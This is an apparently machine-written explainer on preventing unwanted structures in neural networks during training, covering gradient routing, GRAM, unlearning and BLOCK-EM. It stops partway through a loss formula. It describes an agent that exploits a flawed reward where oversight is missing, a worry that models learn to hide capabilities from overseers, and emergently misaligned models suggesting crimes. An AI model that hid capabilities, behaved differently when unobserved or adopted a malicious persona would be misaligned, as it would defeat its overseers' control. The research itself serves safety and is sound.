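# Preventing unwanted internal structures from forming during neural network training

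## What it means to stop an internal structure from forming

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure sets automatically. Engineers choose the network's layout, the training data and the score that training should improve, but not the internal structures that form as a result. A large language model develops structures for recalling facts or keeping track of grammar, for example, and researchers usually find them afterwards, if at all. Some structures may be unwanted, such as those that hold knowledge that would help someone make a pathogen or those that produce a habit of flattering the user. The standard remedy is to train the finished model further until it stops showing the unwanted behaviour. In a smaller line of work, researchers intervene while the structures are still forming,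 in the hope that the finished model will need no repair.

An internal structure here means a feature, a circuit or a set of parameters inside a network that performs an identifiable function. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to a concept. A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out a computation.

### How training builds structure

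A language model learns by predicting text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The loss is a number that measures how bad the predictions are. For every parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this over billions of tokens. Nothing in the rule refers to circuits or concepts. A structure grows because a long run of small changes, most of which lowered the loss a little, happened to strengthen it. That holds for harmful structures as much as for useful ones, as long as they help to predict the training text.

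Induction heads are a well-studied case. They are attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model with induction heads uses the first A B to predict C. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how Olsson and colleagues observed these heads forming. Early in training, the models relied on token frequencies and did not use the earlier A B. Then, in a narrow window roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, the heads formed and the models became sharply better at using earlier context. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to build in one part of the circuit, one-layer models gained this ability, which they otherwise never do.

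Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) ran the opposite experiment in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, blocking a structure to see what would fail to develop. They trained BERT-Base, a 12-layer model of about 110 million parameters that learns by filling in masked words. In ordinary runs, some of its attention heads abruptly come to focus on words grammatically linked to the current one, such as the object of a verb. This happens during a steep drop in the loss around 20,000 to 30,000 steps into training, and soon afterwards the model begins to tell grammatical sentences from near-identical ungrammatical ones. The researchers added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically linked words. When they kept this penalty on throughout training, the attention pattern did not form and the jump in grammatical ability did not occur.

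The penalty also made the model worse at its basic task of predicting words. Training still favored a lower loss, and at about 6,000 steps the network picked up some other strategy, earlier than it otherwise would have. The results also depended on when the penalty was lifted. When Chen and colleagues lifted it after 3,000 steps, the model developed the attention pattern after all and for a while outperformed the model trained without it. When they kept the penalty on past the point where the other strategy set in, performance suffered and the pattern stayed blocked long after the penalty was removed.

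### Directions and SAE latents

As text passes through a network, each layer turns it into lists of numbers, called activations, which are often thousands long. A representation is the pattern of activations by which the network encodes something, such as a concept. Researchers often treat it as a direction. If h is the list of activations and φ is a direction in the same space, the product φᵀh measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h pushes the model's behaviour towards it. One such direction steers models towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues warn that this direction may not be the only form in which the model represents refusal, and that other structures may have the same effect without being noticed, which matters for any attempt to block a structure from forming.

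Single neurons make poor units of analysis, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that networks pack more features into their activations than the activations have dimensions, so the features have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that tries to pull them apart. It describes each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder E computes the coefficients z = E(h), its decoder D rebuilds the activations, and training minimises

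‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

in which the squared term penalises poor reconstruction and the λ term penalises the use of many entries at once. An SAE latent is one feature in that dictionary. Researchers label a latent by looking at the passages that activate it most, and the labels are approximate. Latents can duplicate one another, a broad latent may stay quiet because a narrower one has taken over part of its work, and two SAEs that start from different random values may arrive at different dictionaries. A latent that reads zero is therefore weak evidence that the concept is missing.

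### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is something a model knows or can do, such as knowledge of virology. A disposition is a tendency in how a model behaves across situations, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) express the difference mathematically, calling dispositions "propensities". They model the chance that a system of capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b as σ(a(θ − b)), an S-shaped curve whose steepness is a. On this curve, more capability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity is within a certain range. Their example is risk aversion, where too little makes a system reckless and too much leaves it paralysed.

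Prevention should have different aims for knowledge and for dispositions. A developer can reasonably want a model with no weapons-relevant virology at all, but it makes much less sense to push a model as far from sycophancy as possible, because it would then reject users' valid corrections. Dispositions are also harder to trace to a source. Knowledge of virology comes largely from documents that a classifier can recognise. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of one model, says that unsafe propensities can emerge without anyone explicitly teaching them.

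### Absent, silenced or rerouted

Suppose a developer intervenes during training and the model then fails every virology question in the test. The structure may be absent, meaning no part of the network performs its function. It may be silenced, meaning the parameters still perform the function but something later in the network keeps the result from reaching the output. Or the function may be rerouted, meaning the place the developer blocked is inactive but other features or layers perform the function instead. Anyone who monitors only the blocked place can easily miss rerouting, and a behavioural test detects it only if the prompts happen to trigger the function.

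Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show that a model's output is a poor guide to whether a feature is gone or only unreported. They used a tiny autoencoder that compresses 16 input features into four hidden values and then reconstructs them, so they could trace each feature's contribution exactly. They trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, while keeping the encoder (the part that forms the representation) fixed. B's output fell to almost nothing. Averaged over 100 models, the output scored 0.505 at distinguishing inputs containing B from the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they restored a single number, the bias on B's output, to its earlier value, the score rose to 0.815. They acknowledge that fixing the encoder guaranteed the representation would survive, so the informative result is that such a small change restored detection.

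When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder change as well, B's contribution to the hidden values shrank to about a hundredth of its former size, and restoring the bias had no effect. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden values, also dropped to near chance. A more flexible classifier still scored 0.722 and fell to chance only when noise was added. Absence therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and whether B counts as absent depends on how sensitive the test is. They leave open whether language models behave the same way.

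Ablation, which means deleting or zeroing part of a network, helps locate a function. If a behaviour disappears when a part is removed, that part was contributing to it. But each ablation tests one snapshot of one model. Barez and colleagues note that the parts that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists. Chen and colleagues add that ablating a finished model cannot show whether the model needed a part while it was learning.

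### Unlearning, and the reasons for acting earlier

The main alternative to prevention is unlearning, which alters an already trained model so that it loses a capability or some knowledge. The developer assembles a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which the model should still perform well. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random vector while keeping its activations on the retain set close to their original values.

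Unlearning methods applied after training tend to suppress an ability without removing it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites a series of results in which fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) on very few examples brought the lost ability back. It sets a stricter goal, "robust unlearning", which requires that a model lack the internal mechanism for a task, not just perform the task poorly. It argues that existing methods are weak because it is very hard to find the exact parts responsible for an ability once training has finished. A developer who controls where or whether a structure forms does not have to search for it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) offers some direct support for intervening during training. It tested models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At the largest size, about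 150,000 tokens of medical text undid RMU, an unlearning method applied after training. It took about 2.1 million tokens to restore medical knowledge that had been suppressed throughout pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text.

Developers can step in at four points:

- Data: data filtering leaves the unwanted material out of the training set, as the Deep Ignorance project did with biohazard-related text for models of 6.9 billion parameters.
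- Loss: a penalty makes the unwanted structure costly, as in the BERT experiment, and a representation penalty does this for chosen internal features by growing as they become more active.
- Activations: preventative steering adds a trait's direction to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, so that the weights need not learn the trait.
- Gradients: gradient routing masks the gradients so that chosen examples update only chosen parts of the network, which the developer can later ablate.

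These methods require different knowledge in advance. Filtering and routing require labels on at least some of the data. A penalty or a steering direction requires a representation that someone has already identified, so any errors in that identification carry over to the method.

### What "reliably" would require

One good test score after training is not enough to show that a behaviour has been "reliably" prevented, a word that should mean at least four things. One is that the behaviour stays absent on new prompts, including prompts unlike those the developer used to define the block. Glarou and Jaggi ran a test of this kind, suppressing medical knowledge using a subset of the medical web documents they had filtered out. Performance also fell on research papers and medical exam questions, neither of which they had used for the suppression.

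The structure should also remain absent if training continues. Each further step applies the same pressure to lower the loss, features drift, and mechanisms take on new uses, so a check at one point is weak evidence about a later one. Barez and colleagues sketch a procedure in which developers monitor a chosen quantity during training, intervene when it leaves a range fixed beforehand, and test again later for the problem's return. No published system yet runs the whole procedure at scale.

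Later fine-tuning is a harsher test because it may teach the material again. In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the model on the removed material and measure how quickly the capability returns. Any capable network will learn virology if trained on enough of it, so it makes more sense to compare the treated model with one that never saw the material than to require permanent ignorance. If the treated model relearns much faster, some of the original learning probably survived.

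The remaining requirement is that harm to the model's other abilities stays acceptably small. In Glarou and Jaggi's 1.03-billion-parameter model, filtering and suppression together raised the loss on medical questions by 4.09 relative to a model trained on the full data. They also raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59 and on general questions by 0.16. Filtering alone raised the biology loss by 0.44 and the general loss by 0.03, but it raised the medical loss by only 1.27. Biology suffers more than other subjects because it overlaps with medicine. Cloud and colleagues point out that when two capabilities share mechanisms in this way, weakening one may necessarily harm the other. They claim only that their method could plausibly improve this tradeoff.

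## The case for confining a capability to parameters that can be deleted

Cloud and colleagues let a network learn a capability but control which parameters it goes into, so that a developer can delete those parameters after training. Alex Turner, who supervised the work, explained the reasoning in a talk in October 2024. A model trained to help with machine-learning research may also learn a good deal about human psychology, because that knowledge helps it predict text. A developer who worries that the model will use it to game its overseers could penalise correct predictions on psychological text. But the penalty applies only to the data the developer has chosen, and Turner thinks it may teach the network to hide the capability on that data rather than lose it.

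Turner gave no experimental evidence for the claim about penalties, and the evidence from small models is mixed. In a tiny autoencoder that Samanta and colleagues trained, the suppressed feature stayed largely intact only when they froze the encoder, so a penalty can hide a capability without removing it but does not always do so.

On this view, routing avoids the problem because it leaves the behavioural objective unchanged. When the network trains on a virology paper, it is still scored on how well it predicts the next word, so withholding what it has learned would not improve its score. The developer uses the label "virology" only to decide which parameters learn from the paper. Cloud and colleagues call this mechanistic supervision, which means using labelled data to shape a network's internals.

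### How the mask works

Training finds the gradient by working backwards from the loss. If an intermediate value v feeds into several later values u, the chain rule adds up v's effect on the loss through each of them. Cloud and colleagues put a weight α on each term of that sum and call the result the routed derivative:

∂̃L/∂̃v = Σ α₍ᵥ,ᵤ₎ · (∂̃L/∂̃u) · (∂u/∂v)

The sum runs over every u that v feeds directly, and the tilde marks a derivative that includes the weights. The calculation starts at the loss, where the derivative is 1. The weights can differ from one training example to the next. If they all equal 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient along a connection, and a negative weight reverses its sign. The weights apply only during the backward pass, so the network computes its predictions as it would without them.

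A separate weight for every connection and every example would take far too much memory. In practice the developer masks the outputs of a few layers and uses one mask per category of data, which adds almost nothing to the cost of a training step. The code needs one extra line per layer:

x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

Here a is the layer's output, m is the mask, and stop(a) has the same value as a but counts as a constant when the software computes gradients. The two terms add up to a for any mask. The gradient passes only through the first term, which multiplies it by m. For example, a neuron with output 2 and mask 0 still passes 2 to the next layer, but no gradient flows back to it.

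Suppose a developer wants to confine knowledge of trees. The natural place is an MLP layer, the part of a transformer block that processes each position in the text separately through a wide row of neurons. The developer adds extra neurons to the row. On a forget example, a story in which the next word is "tree", the original and extra neurons all contribute to the prediction. In the backward pass, the mask is 1 for the extra neurons and 0 for the originals, so the weights that control when the extra neurons fire change to make "tree" more likely, and the corresponding weights of the original neurons stay the same. On a retain example, a story about a girl and her toys, the mask is 1 everywhere and all the neurons learn. The extra neurons can therefore also learn harmless abilities, and deleting them later will somewhat reduce the model's performance on harmless text.

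### Placing digits and California

The simplest test used an autoencoder that compressed each image of a handwritten digit to 32 numbers and then rebuilt it. Its layer sizes imply about 5.3 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the other 16. To check the split, they trained a second decoder that received only the 16 numbers meant for 5–9. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 on those digits and 0.32 on 0–4. It produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

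An ordinary autoencoder trained only on the digits 5–9 reconstructed 0–4 just as well, with an error of 0.08 on both. Leaving 0–4 out of the training data did not stop the network from learning to reconstruct them, because the same strokes make up all ten digits.

The split also depended on a penalty that pushes most of the 32 numbers towards zero. When the researchers dropped the penalty and gave each group of digits its own decoder, the error on 0–4 fell to 0.09 and the separation disappeared. A network trained only on 5–9, with a similar penalty but no routing, had an error of 0.27 on the unseen digits. The penalty was clearly responsible for much of the separation. Routing was still necessary to separate the digits inside one network trained on all of them, since with the penalty alone that network had an error of 0.13 on both groups.

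In a 303-million-parameter language model, the researchers routed a single token, " California", to one entry in the residual stream, the list of activations that every layer reads and adds to. Whenever the next token was " California", they blocked the gradient to all the other entries in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens that aligned best with the chosen entry included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. Changing that entry while the model generated text usually made it write about California or American states, though one of the five printed samples was about the nervous system. Further down the list of 300 matching tokens are "villain", "Jesus" and "timeout", so the entry also picked up some unrelated material.

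### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues turned the idea into a method for removing capabilities, which they call Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA). The developer adds new components to an untrained model, routes the forget data to them during training, and sets the new components' parameters to zero at the end.

They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five MLP layers. The strength of the routing depended on how much more common a word was in the forget set than elsewhere. "Tree" got the full mask, "bird" got a partial one because it is more common in stories with trees, and "fish" trained as normal. After deleting the added neurons, they fine-tuned the model on 64 retain stories to repair the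 damage, usually for no more than two steps.

When the researchers deleted the same extra neurons from a control model trained without routing, it lost almost nothing, so routing had put the knowledge in those neurons. However, when every tree story was labelled, RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations, raised the loss on tree stories more than ERA did. ERA did better than RMU only when some labels were missing. ERA also made the model worse on the retain set, increasingly so as the researchers routed more data.

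The models' stories show how deleting a capability differs from never learning it. Cloud and colleagues gave each model an opening line about a big oak tree. A model trained only on the retain set wrote a fairly normal story in which the tree was a character called Bob. The ERA model produced broken sentences. When the opening line was about a girl named Lily, most of the ERA model's story was readable, but a noun was missing where the children "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy".

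The details of ERA also weaken the claim that routing leaves the objective unchanged. For the most strongly routed words, the mask on the original neurons was −0.75, so the gradient pushed those neurons towards worse predictions while the added neurons learned to make better ones. This is close to penalizing part of the network. Cloud and colleagues call it an "internal tug of war" and worried that it might explain their result, but their preliminary measurements suggest that it does not. The ERA model was better than the filtered model on the routed words and worse on words in tree stories that they had not routed.

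### An agent under partial oversight

Turner's worry about penalties is easiest to examine in the group's experiment with a small simulated agent. Cloud and colleagues placed the agent on a 5-by-5 grid with two special squares, a diamond and a ghost, and wanted it to go to the diamond. Each special square has a flag showing whether it is under oversight, and the agent receives these flags as input. If the agent ends on a special square without oversight, the training signal records only that it reached one of the two. Because the agent has information that the supervisor lacks, no reward function can fully specify the desired behaviour.

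In the naive version, the agent received +1 for reaching the diamond or a ghost, except that it received −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to walk to other ghosts when they were closer than the diamond. The agent was correctly following a flawed reward, which gave it +1 for reaching those other ghosts, even though its behaviour looks like what Turner described.

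For the routed version, the researchers built a small network from a "diamond expert", a "ghost expert" and a gate that mixes their outputs. The agent received a reward of +1 for reaching either square. Under oversight, the gradient updated only the diamond expert when the agent reached a diamond, and only the ghost expert when it reached a ghost. Episodes without oversight trained the whole network normally. After training, the researchers fixed the gate so only the diamond expert was active.

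With oversight on 5% of squares, the diamond expert did about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. At 1%, it still outperformed them. A third agent trained only on episodes whose outcome the supervisor could see, and below 40% oversight it never learned to take the shortest path to the diamond. The agent's actions affect which outcomes the supervisor sees, so the episodes it learned from were not a random sample.

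The routed agent rarely sought out the ghost, but it did not avoid it either. If the ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond, the agent walked into it. Its best score at 10% oversight was about 0.2 below that of an idealised agent trained on a random sample of fully labelled episodes. The routing also relied on the gate, which the researchers trained with an extra loss term. Without the gate, the experts began to specialise but then, on average, became more alike again.

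Cloud and colleagues expect different problems for capabilities and dispositions. They count the processing that finds a path to the ghost as a capability, and whatever makes the agent take that path as a disposition. Dispositions may be easier to confine. A security researcher and a criminal hacker need many of the same skills, so a developer might separate the tendency to attack systems even where the skills are inseparable. But further training after the deletion could bring the disposition back. The rest of the network would also have to take over in situations that the deleted part used to handle, and its training doesn't guarantee that it would behave sensibly there. A model that has lost a capability can, at least in principle, safely be trained further on harmless data, but the capability is harder to separate.

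### The absorption hypothesis

A developer who can label dangerous documents could simply delete them, which is easier than routing. The answer from Cloud and colleagues is that labels are never complete, and routing may also capture the documents that the labels miss. They call this absorption and propose that it happens in three steps:

1. Routing a limited set of examples to a region creates features there that are useful for a broader task.
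2. Those features then take part in predictions on related examples that nobody labelled, and reduce the error on them.
3. With less error left to correct, the network does not learn the same features elsewhere.

Suppose a classifier catches some papers on influenza and misses others. When a missed paper appears in training, the designated neurons already respond to the subject and help predict the text. Little error remains, so the other neurons tend to learn little about influenza. The California result fits this account, since information about other states also ended up in the entry that the researchers had reserved for one token.

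The hypothesis also explains why an older method, DEMix, failed when labels were missing. Absorption requires the designated parameters to take part in the prediction, but DEMix gives each type of data its own expert and uses only that expert for the prediction. An unlabelled tree story goes to the expert for general text, which cannot use the tree expert's parameters and so has to learn about trees separately.

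Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, looked for the effect in the gradients of a 64-million-parameter model. The model had learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, with the Spanish routed to a small set of parameters. After training, they removed all the masks, gave the model new stories and measured how strongly each story would change each group of parameters, relative to the group's size. Spanish stories would mainly change the Spanish parameters, and English stories would mainly change the rest.

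This supports absorption, with two reservations. First, the remaining parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size cannot explain why so little Spanish got into them. Shilov and colleagues think the direction of the updates also matters. Second, they had trained this model with perfect labels. The measurement shows where updates from new text go once a capability is in place, but it is weaker evidence of how the capability gathers in the deletable parameters when many labels are missing.

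### Two later versions

Shilov and colleagues measured these gradients in a model trained with Selective Gradient Masking, their version of gradient routing. They reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the forget data. In a 254-million-parameter model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons per layer.

The first change is where the mask is applied. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients as usual, then set those for the retain parameters to zero just before the update, so a forget example changes only the reserved parameters. ERA, by contrast, masks the gradient at a neuron's output, which also stops it from reaching earlier layers through that neuron and so changes how those layers learn. Under ERA, forget data can also still alter the weights that carry the neuron's output onwards.

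The second change concerns the retain data. On examples confidently labelled as harmless, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero while the model makes its prediction, so the rest of the network learns to work without them before they are deleted. Examples without a confident label train the whole network in the ordinary way, so absorption can still occur.

Strict masking can also keep a model from learning the capability well. Before deletion, the 254-million-parameter model with biology routed to the reserved parameters performed only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and let biology text update some of the shared weights, that shortfall dropped to 30%. It rose to 88% after deletion, so deletion still removed most of the biology knowledge. A developer who wants to offer the full model to trusted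 users would need something like this looser masking.

Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM, is designed for that use. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive topic to every MLP layer, next to a large core that is always active. The output of the layer is

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where Eᵢ is the core or one of the modules and mᵢ is 1 if it is switched on and 0 if it is off. A biosecurity laboratory could receive the model with its virology module on, and everyone else could receive it with the module off.

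During training on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. This text always updates the module but only sometimes updates the core. General text always updates the core, and some batches also use a randomly chosen module so that the core learns to work with or without modules.

| Method | On a forget example | On a retain example | What the developer removes |
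|---|---|---|---|
| Expand, Route, Ablate | All neurons predict. The added neurons learn, and the gradient to the original ones in the chosen layers is reduced or reversed. | All parameters predict and learn. | The added neurons |
| Selective Gradient Masking | All parameters predict. Only the reserved ones learn. | The reserved parameters are zero. The rest predict and learn. | The reserved heads and neurons |
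| GRAM | The core and the topic's module predict. The module always learns, the core sometimes. | The core predicts and learns, sometimes together with a random module. | The modules that a given user should not have |

### GRAM with full labels

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with the most direct alternative, which is to train a separate model for each combination of topics and filter the other topics out of its data. They express the results as a compute ratio:

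CR = L⁻¹(loss of the model tested) / L⁻¹(loss of the baseline)

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data, and L⁻¹ gives the training step at which it reached a given loss. A ratio of 0.6 on a topic means the tested model predicts text on that topic as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training.

Their first test used a 26-million-parameter model and two million children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics got modules, and the other 44 trained the core. Averaged over the settings in which a topic was meant to stay, GRAM scored 0.95 on it and the filtered models scored 0.96. On the core topics, GRAM scored 0.94 and the filtered models 0.96. On one of the removed topics, stories about a deadline, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered models 0.65. These scores are still fairly high because what a model learns from other stories also applies to stories about a deadline. The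 realistic target for GRAM is to match the filtered models, and it did so here with one training run instead of the five that filtering needed.

In the second, more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or proprietary code. GRAM's performance was again close to that of the filtered models on general text, retained domains and removed domains. It used the same training compute as the baseline, a fifth of what filtering needed for five combinations of domains.

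It did so even though the core learned from half of the batches in the four domains. Confinement in GRAM is therefore only partial during training. The shared parameters are trained on virology data, but only while the virology module is active, and absorption may keep most of the specialised knowledge in the module. Roland and colleagues say they have yet to test this explanation directly.

A simpler method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), did about as well as GRAM on general text and on both the kept and the removed domains. LoRA freezes a trained model and adds small trainable matrices to it. The researchers trained a model on the general data alone, then added one LoRA adapter for each domain. They caution that the small amount of specialised data favoured LoRA, which may lack the capacity to learn from more. Even so, at this scale, a developer with complete labels could get most of the benefit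 by filtering the data first and adding the dangerous knowledge afterwards in adapters.

GRAM did better than LoRA when the researchers switched on several modules at once. Its performance on virology stayed the same with all four modules active, although the model had never trained in that state, while LoRA got worse when they combined its adapters. One training run with four modules can therefore provide 16 versions of a model. GRAM also removed far more of the capability than LoRA or filtering did when half the data had no labels.

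### Entangled skills and the price of confinement

The most serious objection to confinement, which Cloud and colleagues raise themselves, is that harmful and harmless skills may depend on the same parts of the network. Much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. If a developer filters out only the text about weapons, the model may infer the missing information from general sources, but filtering out everything relevant makes the model useless for biology.

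They reply that routing could confine a narrower set of capabilities than broad filtering would remove, leaving general biology knowledge in the rest of the model. If even this is impossible, the developer could keep the module and treat strong activity in it as a warning that the model is using the capability. Roland and colleagues are more cautious and say that when capabilities overlap substantially, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

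Shilov and colleagues used a 254-million-parameter model to compare Selective Gradient Masking with two ways of filtering biology out of the training data. The narrow filter removed only articles classed as biology, and the broad one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking harmed performance on those neighbouring subjects, leaving the model as good as an ordinary one trained with 38% less compute. The equivalent reduction in compute was 7% for the narrow filter and 67% for the broad one. On biology itself, it was 99% for masking and 95–96% for the two filters. Shilov and colleagues argue that masking removes more biology for any given level of performance on the neighbouring subjects, and their training curves support this. But a developer comparing only the finished models might well prefer the narrow filter, which removed nearly as much biology and did much less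 damage to the neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering could be practical in this setup, but expect it to do worse with larger models that can learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses.

Routing also takes a lot of tuning. According to Cloud and colleagues, the results are sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask weights, which makes it hard to balance removal against damage to the rest of the model. They compare choosing a mask to choosing a network's architecture, which relies on intuition followed by small trials. When they routed to attention heads instead of MLP neurons, deletion harmed performance on the retain set much more. They also routed each language token without regard to context, which may not work for a capability without a characteristic vocabulary.

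Newer versions of the method waste less compute. When Cloud and colleagues presented the method on the forum LessWrong, one commenter was unsure whether techniques like it could ever need less than ten times the compute of ordinary training. In a comparison by Shilov and colleagues, a model trained with the original version finished only about as far along as a narrowly filtered model was after 20% of its training. Selective Gradient Masking reduced the setback in general knowledge to the equivalent of around 5% of training compute, and GRAM stayed close to the baseline on general text at 800 million parameters.

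These figures all measure how well the models predict text, and none of the models had gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues do not know whether that training would strengthen or weaken the separation. They also expect that putting GRAM into production would take significant engineering work and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. In a summary published in July 2026, they describe the research as preliminary and say that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied GRAM to its production models.

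## The case for blocking the representation that carries a behaviour

Gradient routing depends on labelled text, but a disposition may have no obvious text to label, because a model can pick up a general disposition from much narrower examples. The disposition may be easier to recognise inside the model, so some researchers look for the internal features that cause a bad disposition, then change the training to prevent those features from strengthening. They have tested this mainly on emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

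### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained one model on incorrect answers about car maintenance, then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money, while the original GPT-4o's list began with freelance work.

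Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in eight fields, from health to maths. Training on incorrect advice caused broad misalignment in all of them, while training on correct advice did not. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when reinforcement learning rewarded it for wrong answers. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score for each answer, which carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues take the o3-mini result as a hint that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

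The apparent intention behind the examples matters too. When Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but presented it as teaching material, broad misalignment did not appear. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain both results by the personas, or characters, that a model can adopt. The probability that it gives answer y to prompt x is

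P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

where the sum runs over the personas p. In the original model, P(p | x) depends on the prompt, so a question about software security brings out a security engineer and a child's question brings out a teacher. If every training example reads like the work of a malicious character, fine-tuning makes that character more likely on all prompts, including those about money or history. With the teaching material, the character that spreads is an educator, which does no harm.

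### Evidence that a few features are responsible

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the activations of its middle layer and picked the 1,000 latents whose activation rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then steered the model along each latent's direction and identified the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The top one, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that assign a model a role to get around its safety training. Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. The rise in this latent's activation also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error.

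Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining exposes the model to many kinds of character. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss by making bad car advice more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. If training could not strengthen that character, the model would have to learn the bad advice some other way, perhaps as the narrow skill shown in the data.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could also return misaligned models almost to their original rates of misaligned answers.

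However, the models that Wang and colleagues trained on different kinds of bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and no single latent reproduced any of these patterns. For instance, steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as brittle, with only limited evidence for a stable internal signature. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the lengths of the answers in the data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. If the internal causes also vary this much with the data, latents found in one training run may be the wrong ones to block in another.

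### How BLOCK-EM selects its latents

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, turned the idea into a training method. Their main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model with 8 billion parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 latents that reads the output of layer 20. They first train one copy of the model in the ordinary way on incorrect financial advice until it is broadly misaligned, and compare it with the original. They then search for latents in three stages, all using 44 general prompts from Wang and colleagues.

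1. **Activation shifts.** For each latent k, they calculate Δₖ, its average activation in the misaligned model minus its average in the original. They keep the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
2. **Induce and repair.** A latent may shift without causing anything. They therefore steer the original model in the direction in which the latent moved, to see whether misalignment appears, and steer the misaligned model the opposite way, to see whether it recedes. The steering strengths are the same for every latent. The best 40 from each group go forward.
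3. **Calibrated ranking.** Some latents tolerate a harder push than others before the model starts to write nonsense. For each one, the researchers try a range of strengths and take the strongest that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The latent's score is the misalignment it induces at that strength plus the misalignment it repairs.

For example, suppose that steering with a latent raises the original model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 10% and lowers the misaligned model's rate from 40% to 25%. The latent scores 25 points (10 + 15). The 20 latents with the highest scores form the set K. For the main experiments, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a slightly different rule. They discarded latents that could not both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one, then ranked the rest by the reduction alone. They saw no meaningful difference between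 the two rules.

### The penalty

With the latents chosen, the researchers discard the misaligned copy and fine-tune the original model again, this time with an extra term in the loss:

L_total = L_SFT + λ · L_block

L_block = E[ Σ_{k∈K⁺} max(0, zₖ − zₖᵇᵃˢᵉ)² + Σ_{k∈K⁻} max(0, zₖᵇᵃˢᵉ − zₖ)² ]

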